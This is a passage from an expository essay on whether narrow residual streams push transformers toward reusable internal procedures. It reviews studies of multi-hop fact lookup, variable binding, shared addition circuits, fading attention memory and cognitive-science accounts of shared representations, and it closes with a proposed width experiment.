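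*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) describes a related tradeoff for chains of reasoning. The number of steps a transformer could handle in one pass grows exponentially with the number of layers, but so does the capacity it needs, which makes training difficult. One small transformer solved every three-step problem but only 46% of four-step problems and 25% of five-step problems.

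Attention can sometimes avoid the tradeoff by spreading the work over several tokens. If the 16 numbers appear in order, the token for every second number can combine that number with the one before it in the first step. The token for the fourth number can then fetch the first pair's result from the token for the second number, and larger groups can combine in the same way. The calculation takes four steps, and no token needs more than two live values at once. This works only if the method for combining the numbers is set before they appear. If the instruction comes at the end, the tokens after it have to do the work.

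### Using the same procedure twice

Each layer of a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a layer that can add two numbers can do so at eight tokens at once. Adding a third number to the result at the same token has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights, so the model needs a second copy of the procedure. The serial calculation with 16 inputs holds few values at a time, but it could need copies of the same operation in 15 layers.

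In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) studied this problem with questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" A model could memorise the answer to every such question, or store the individual facts and look up two in turn. Identifying one of 1,000 people takes about 10 bits. With 17 relations, the two options compare as follows.

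| Procedure | Entries stored | Bits in the weights | Intermediate people to hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up the whole answer | 289,000 | 2.9 million | None |
| Look up two facts, with a copy of all facts for each step | 34,000 | 340,000 | One |
| Look up two facts, using one copy twice | 17,000 | 170,000 | One |

Memorising whole answers takes the most space in the weights but the least in the residual stream. The fully reusable procedure takes the least space in the weights, but it holds as many values in the stream at once as the version with two copies. Limited width therefore does not favour the reusable procedure.

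Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with up to 15 million parameters on facts about invented people. They compared how much each model learned with an earlier estimate that transformers can store about two bits per parameter. When models answered directly, their capacity best matched the prediction for two copies of the facts. These models also failed to use a fact in a position where it had never been used in training. For example, a model might learn who Bob's mother is but be unable to use that as the first step of a longer question. When models wrote down the intermediate person before answering, their capacity was closer to the prediction for a single copy.

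The capacity estimates are rough. The models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, instead of two. Linear classifiers did not clearly detect the intermediate person inside the models. The failures on facts in new positions are stronger evidence that the models had not learned one shared lookup procedure.

Scarcity can even keep a model memorising. When Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relations to four, some very small models memorised the answer to each two-step question, although they would have done better by learning the individual facts and combining them. Johnston and colleagues think that the memorised answers had filled the weights, so a model would have had to get worse at those answers before it could learn the facts. These models were short of weights rather than width, but they show that scarcity does not always lead training to the most efficient procedure.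 Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, and it may never reach a better procedure if the steps towards it increase the error.

Models can learn longer chains, but this takes much more training. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on chains of two, three and four facts. In the larger of their two datasets, the models learned two-step questions from 20,000 examples, three-step questions from 200,000 and four-step questions from 2 million. When training began with shorter questions and moved on to longer ones, 100,000 four-step examples were enough.

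The model that learned four-step questions found one person after another in successive layers, all at the final token. Replacing the first intermediate person affected the answer mainly when done in the first layer, presumably because the model no longer needed that person afterwards. This procedure needs to hold very few values at once, so limited width probably wasn't what made it hard to learn.

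Yao and colleagues also proved a bound that they describe as a tradeoff between width and depth. If attention does not depend on the person the question starts with, then for some sets of relations a chain of k steps requires

L ≥ k/(8pdH)

where L is the number of layers, p the number of bits per number, d the width and H the number of heads. With the width of 768 and 12 heads of the smallest GPT-2, and 16-bit numbers, one layer satisfies this for chains of up to about 1.2 million steps. The bound therefore cannot explain why their models spread four steps over several layers.

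Much larger models can have trouble with two steps. The November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models*, a series of controlled experiments, tested whether models could follow a link from one person to another and then retrieve a birth year. Most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, but lost most of that advantage when the text also contained 500 tokens of background material. A model can still combine two familiar facts in one pass, as Claude did when it answered how many legs the animal that spins webs has.

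It is less clear how often models do this in practice. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier work that found no evidence that models use later layers to combine partial results. That work averaged its measurements over all the tokens in an answer, which could hide combining that happens at only a few tokens.

Chain of thought makes it easy for a model to use a procedure repeatedly, but it also eases any shortage of space in the residual stream. Finding reusable procedures in models that use chain of thought would therefore be weak evidence that a narrow stream had produced them.

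### Could sharing cause the limit?

Some cognitive scientists argue that sharing representations between tasks causes limited capacity, rather than the reverse. Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), ask why people can do so few demanding tasks at once when the brain does so much in parallel. They argue that shared representations help people learn new tasks quickly but make those tasks interfere with one another.

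Suppose a network can read a printed word aloud and name the colour of its ink, and now has to learn to respond to the word by hand. It will learn faster if it reuses its existing representation of words. But if it then tries to name the colour aloud while responding to the word by hand, the shared representation also triggers reading the word aloud, which interferes with naming the colour. The network has to do the two tasks one at a time, even if it has plenty of spare neurons. Learning a separate representation of words for the new task would avoid the conflict but take longer.

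The shared format in the pressure claim's last premise could cause the same kind of conflict. A routine that compares prices, dates and heights in one format is useful for many tasks, but two tasks that need it at the same token may interfere with each other. Musslick and Cohen cite simulations in which even modest sharing sharply reduced the number of tasks a network could do at once, and the effect was stronger in networks with more layers.

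Musslick and Cohen apply the same reasoning to working memory. In their model, separate groups of neurons store items with the help of a shared pool of neurons. The connections to the pool are random, and items interfere when they activate some of the same neurons there. They conclude that memory capacity can be limited even if the number of neurons in the pool is not. However, if the overlaps are random, a larger pool should reduce the interference, just as a wider stream reduces the overlap between random directions.

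Overlaps between representations are harder to remove when they serve a purpose. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and Cohen argue that the representations that generalise best are also easy to confuse. If orange and red have similar representations, someone who knows that red berries are poisonous will be wary of orange ones, but may also misremember an orange square as red.

Building representations from parts has a similar drawback. If a person represents objects by combining five properties with ten possible values each, 50 representations are enough to describe 100,000 objects, including ones the person has never seen. But two objects that share four properties differ in only a fifth of their code. Giving every object an unrelated code would keep them further apart, but the person would have to learn each code separately. Frankland and colleagues think that people learn separate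 codes for familiar combinations, which would explain why chunking and practice increase capacity.

These similarities would do no harm if the brain could read its representations perfectly. In simulations for a revised draft by Frankland, Webb and colleagues, a tiny amount of noise severely limited the number of items. An earlier version showed the same effect without deliberate noise because the computer's rounding errors acted as noise.

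In a transformer, interference between features could act as noise, so width and sharing might both contribute to a working-memory limit. A wider stream would reduce accidental overlaps, but it might not separate contents that overlap because they have similar meanings, as the J-lens vectors for different animals do.

Frankland and colleagues predict that large AI models will have trouble with several unfamiliar items at once, despite their vast numbers of parameters. They cite *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), which examines why models that could describe complex images often failed to count or locate several objects. It attributes such failures to difficulty binding features to objects when all the objects share the same feature representations. These failures fit the prediction, but the models are from 2024, and too little training on counting could also explain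 some of the errors.

Limited capacity and sharing should occur together whichever causes the other, so finding both in a model would not identify the cause, but changing one of them could. If width is the cause, widening the stream should let a model use more contents at once and rely less on shared procedures. If sharing is the cause, widening the stream should make little difference, but training a model to use separate representations for different tasks should let it do more of them at once.

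## Do experiments show that memory limits produce reusable procedures?

Experiments show that trained transformers reuse some internal procedures, and that one kind of memory limit slightly improves what small transformers learn. They do not yet show that memory limits produce the reuse. The studies of reuse did not vary a memory limit, and the study that did vary one limited how well a model could read earlier words, not the width of its residual stream.

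### One concept, many questions

A procedure can serve many tasks only if it accepts inputs in a common format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested for such a format with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question about each. For a country, these included questions about its capital, main language and continent. Anthropic swapped the J-lens vector for the word in the prompt, such as "France", with the vector for another, such as "China", and made the same swap for every question. If all the questions draw on one representation of the country, every answer should change to the answer for China.

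This happened in 42 of 48 trials with countries. The swap worked less often with months, rarely with animals, and in none of the 48 trials with numbers. Overall, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when Anthropic doubled the strength of the swap. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the right answer for the original word.

The failures came mostly from words whose J-lens vectors were only weakly present to begin with, and number words had the weakest. Anthropic suggests that Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for the number words. The zero is therefore poor evidence that arithmetic lacks a shared format.

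Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the experiment described earlier also changed several answers at once. Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and the franc instead of the peseta as the country's currency before the euro.

These results are better evidence for shared inputs than for shared procedures, because the circuits that look up capitals and currencies could be entirely separate and still read the same vector.

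The model's weights also fit this common format. Anthropic measured how strongly each MLP layer responds to different directions. In the middle layers, the response to J-lens vectors was up to about ten times as strong as the response to random directions, while the response to the output directions of single neurons was about the same as to random ones. Anthropic also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions from adjacent layers. The best match was a J-lens vector for 60–65% of neurons in the middle layers, compared with about 15% in earlier ones. Many neurons therefore seem suited to reading J-space contents, but, as noted earlier, such a format would be useful at any width.

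### One addition routine for several tasks

Addition provides better evidence of shared procedures. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that when Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the 12 months in a circle, which a model could count around to get the answer.

The features that compute the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers instead of every 12, so they suit ordinary addition. For example, a feature that repeats every 10 numbers can track the last digit of the sum, which is 4 for 8 + 6. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes the same routine as an "addition module" that the model seems to use for several tasks with a similar structure.

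Other models also reuse arithmetic circuits and representations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same addition circuitry in very different contexts. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which they use to add and subtract. The helix also plays a part in multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) found that small transformers trained on both addition and subtraction use some of the same circuits for both.

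Limited space in the residual stream is a hard way to explain why Llama computes 14 before reaching February. A table of month sums would give February directly, whereas the shared addition routine requires the stream to hold both an intermediate number and the information that the answer should be a month. The shared routine saves weights rather than space in the stream. Ordinary sums are also probably much more common in training text than sums of months, so the model may have learned general addition first and later reused it for months.

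Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. If narrow streams encouraged sharing, we would expect the smaller model to share more, because smaller models are usually narrower.

The other comparison comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave models a few descriptions, each paired with the word it defines, and then asked for the word that fits a new description. In Llama-3.1 70B, they found a set of directions along which the concepts keep much the same arrangement whichever examples the prompt contains. When they scrambled the descriptions in the examples and then restored only this part of the residual vector, the model recovered about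 91% of the log probability it had lost on the right word. The arrangement was more consistent across prompts in larger models than in smaller ones.

Larger models also have more layers and weights, and often more training data, any of which could hide an effect of width. The comparisons are therefore only weak evidence against the claim that memory limits push models toward reusable procedures.

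### Shortcuts first, then a general mechanism

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) watched a reusable procedure develop during training. Their model read 17-line programs and had to give the value of a variable. For example, if a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. Finding the value took one to four steps, and other lines in the program assigned irrelevant variables.

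The model had 12 layers and a width of 512, and it learned in three phases:

1. For the first 800 steps of training, it learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12% of the time.
2. It then learned to give the number on the first or second line. Long chains often start there, so this shortcut raised accuracy to 56%.
3. After about 14,000 steps, it began to learn to follow the chain, and accuracy eventually exceeded 99.9%.

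In the final phase, the number moves along the chain from token to token. In the example, the 8 moves to the vector at "b" in the line q = b, then to the vector at "q" in z = q, and the last layers carry it to the answer. One attention head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, but the first step depended mainly on heads in layers 6 and 7. This is only partial reuse, as expected in a network where each step has to happen in a later layer than the one before.

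The trained model kept some shortcuts alongside the general mechanism. When the answer was on the first line, the model still mostly copied it directly, and the general mechanism overrode this shortcut only when copying would have given the wrong answer. A model can therefore have a reusable procedure and still use a specialised one wherever that works.

A lack of width is probably not why this model learned the general mechanism. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that represent the numbers and 26 that represent the variable names. Swapping only those directions changed the answer as predicted in 92% of tests for numbers and 87% for names, so the mechanism needed only a small part of the 512 dimensions. The training data are a simpler explanation. The model had 450,000 different programs to learn from, and the shortcuts failed on almost half of the programs. Following the chain was probably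 the easiest way to get the programs where they failed right.

### When earlier words fade

The idea that poor memory can help a learner is older than transformers. In 1993, Jeffrey Elman found that simple recurrent networks learned the grammar of a toy language better when he limited their memory early in training. One explanation is that the limit focuses learning on nearby words, where most grammatical relations are. Another is that a learner who can't keep the exact words has to find more abstract patterns to retain anything. The second explanation resembles the pressure claim.

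Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested the idea in transformers with six layers and a width of 384. After each attention head had assigned its weights, they multiplied the weight on a token d places back by a retention factor:

B(d) = 1 if d < E

B(d) = 1 − ((d − E + 1)/(n − E))^(1/(eα)) if E ≤ d < n

Here E is the length of the buffer that is remembered perfectly, n is the length of the text the model can read, α sets how fast memory fades, and e is about 2.718. With E = 10, α = 2 and, for example, n = 266 tokens, the first token beyond the buffer keeps 64% of its weight. A token nine places further back keeps 45%, and one halfway through the text beyond the buffer keeps 12%.

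They trained the models on 10 million words (roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years) and on 100 million words. Much of the text was transcribed speech. For each setting, they trained ten models from different random starting points and compared each with a model with perfect memory that had the same starting point and saw the training text in the same order.

| Training text | Buffer | Change in loss compared with perfect memory |
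| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million words | None | +0.0073 |
| 10 million words | 5 tokens | −0.0059 |
| 10 million words | 10 tokens | −0.0135 |
| 100 million words | 10 tokens | −0.0207 |

Without a buffer, fading made the models slightly worse, and they produced many spelling errors. Many words consist of several tokens, so fading probably disrupted the links between parts of the same word. With a buffer of 5 to 10 tokens, or about three to seven words, fading helped. Thamma and Heilbron added the buffer after seeing the first results, but the benefit held across several buffer lengths and rates of fading, as long as fading was strong enough.

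The gains are small, with perplexity falling by at most about 2%. The gains in loss are about the size of the differences between training runs, but the paired design makes it clear that the gains are real. Fading also raised accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. The increase was 1.0 percentage point after training on 10 million words and 2.3 points after 100 million.

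Grammar scores improved most on relations such as agreement between subject and verb. Thamma and Heilbron think this fits the abstraction explanation, but that the simplest explanation is statistical. Most relations in language are local, and fading builds this pattern into the model from the start, so the model needs less data to learn it. They expect the benefit to shrink in models trained on billions of words. They did not look for shared procedures inside the models, and their results can't show whether the models learned more abstract patterns or just attended more to nearby words.

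Thamma and Heilbron describe related work in which Mita and colleagues began training with a strict memory limit and gradually removed it. Grammar scores improved mainly late in training, when the limit was much looser. This makes it less likely that a tight limit produces the benefit.

Thamma and Heilbron kept the width of the stream fixed, but fading may still have increased the load on it. With a buffer of 10, a head can read up to nine tokens back at full strength. Content from further back can reach the current token at full strength only if tokens in between pass it on, and six layers let it travel up to 54 positions this way. The vectors at those tokens then have to hold content for later use as well as their own. The benefit of fading should depend on width if it comes from this need to compress, but much less so if it comes from a preference for nearby words.

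### Many candidates at one token

A small forum experiment asked how well models can compare several candidates without writing anything down. Alex Mallen's *A quick experiment on LMs' inductive biases* tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, two OpenAI models from 2023. Each candidate was a place number and a list of digits, and its value was the digit at that place, counting from zero. For example:

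- A is (2, [3, 2, 1]), with a value of 1.
- B is (0, [2, 1, 3]), with a value of 2.
- C is (1, [2, 3, 1]), with a value of 3.

The model had to name the candidate with the highest value, here C. Mallen compared three conditions. In one, the model explained its reasoning before answering. In another, it read the instructions first and answered with a single letter, so it could work out each value while reading that candidate. In the third, it read the candidates before the instructions, so it had to do the whole task in the last few tokens.

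Both models did best with written reasoning. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, and neither model could do the task when the instructions came last. This fits the earlier point that a transformer can spread work over several tokens only if the task is already clear when it processes them.

Mallen credits Fabien Roger with an argument about why the last condition is hard. A layer can reuse a circuit only at different positions, so evaluating three candidates in parallel at one position requires three copies of the circuit that finds a value. A limit on what a model can do at one position could therefore favour reuse by spreading the work across several positions. But the limit in this argument is the number of circuits in the weights, and a model with a wider residual stream would still need a copy for each candidate.

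The experiment provides little evidence for the argument. GPT-4-turbo had nearly as much trouble finding the value of a single candidate when the instructions came last, so the difficulty may have had little to do with comparing several candidates. The last condition also gave the models a few token positions instead of exactly one. The models are old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

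### An experiment on width

To test the pressure claim directly, researchers could train models of different widths on tasks that could share a procedure, then measure how much each model shares across the tasks. One suitable task uses eight made-up vocabularies, each with 12 symbols arranged in a circle like the months. The model reads six symbols from one vocabulary, then a question such as "third plus fifth", and answers with a symbol from the same vocabulary.

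A model could learn a separate 144-entry addition table for each of eight vocabularies, which takes 1,152 entries. It could instead convert symbols to numbers, add them using one 144-entry table and convert the result back, as Llama does with months. This takes 336 entries in total, with 144 for the table and 96 for each direction of conversion.

Narrowing the stream might have no effect if attention could still look up the third and fifth symbols when the question arrives, just as narrowing alone did not make toy transformers forget a single coin flip. The experimenters should therefore restrict attention so that the question and answer tokens can read the list only through one summary token, and only at one layer. The residual vector at that token would then have to hold all six symbols.

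The earlier rule of thumb, k ≤ d/(8 ln m), predicts when this would favour a shared format. If each vocabulary has its own feature for every symbol in every place, the dictionary needs 8 × 6 × 12 = 576 features, with six active at a time. A shared format needs 80 features, 72 for numbers in places and eight for the vocabularies, with seven active at a time. At a width of 256, the rule allows about five active features out of 576 and seven out of 80, so only the shared format fits. At a width of 512, both fit easily.

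The advantage of the shared format is small because the limit depends only on the logarithm of the dictionary size. Trained models can also arrange their features better than a random arrangement would. The experimenters should therefore lengthen the lists until the narrow models start making mistakes, and use two-symbol lists as a control that fits at either width.

Halving the width also removes weights, and adding neurons to replace them gives the narrow model another advantage. Training all four combinations of width and neuron count would separate these effects. The table gives the number of weights per layer when the attention heads total 512 dimensions in every model.

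| | 2,048 neurons per layer | 5,120 neurons per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Width 256 | 1.6 million | 3.1 million |
| Width 512 | 3.1 million | 6.3 million |

All four models would have the same depth and training data. An effect of width should appear both between models with the same number of neurons and between the two models with 3.1 million weights per layer.

Sharing could be measured in three ways:

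- **Transfer:** In one vocabulary, training includes only 40 of the 144 sums. A shared routine should help with the other 104, and a model trained on that vocabulary alone would show how many it can work out without help.
- **Swaps:** The experimenters replace the internal representation of a symbol with that of a symbol from another vocabulary, and check whether the answer changes to match.
- **Damage:** They disable the neurons and heads that matter most for sums in one vocabulary, and check whether sums in the others fail too.

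Training should continue well after accuracy first levels off, because Wu and colleagues' model relied on shortcuts for thousands of steps before it learned the general mechanism.

| Result | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow models share more with long lists but not with short ones | A memory limit favours shared procedures, as the pressure claim predicts |
| Narrow models share more with lists of any length | Width affects what models learn, but probably not through a memory limit |
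| Models with fewer weights share more, whatever their width | A shortage of weights favours shared procedures |
| All the models share equally | Something else, such as the variety of tasks, produces the sharing |
| Narrow models make more mistakes with long lists but don't share more | The capacity claim holds for this task, but the pressure claim fails |
| Narrow models share less | A narrow stream favours specialised procedures |

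Mak and Flanigan's design changes the size of the residual stream and little else, so researchers could use it to run a similar test on ordinary text. They could train such models on two languages and measure how many features the languages share at each stream size. Like the original experiment, this would test only a limit on what layers can pass to one another.
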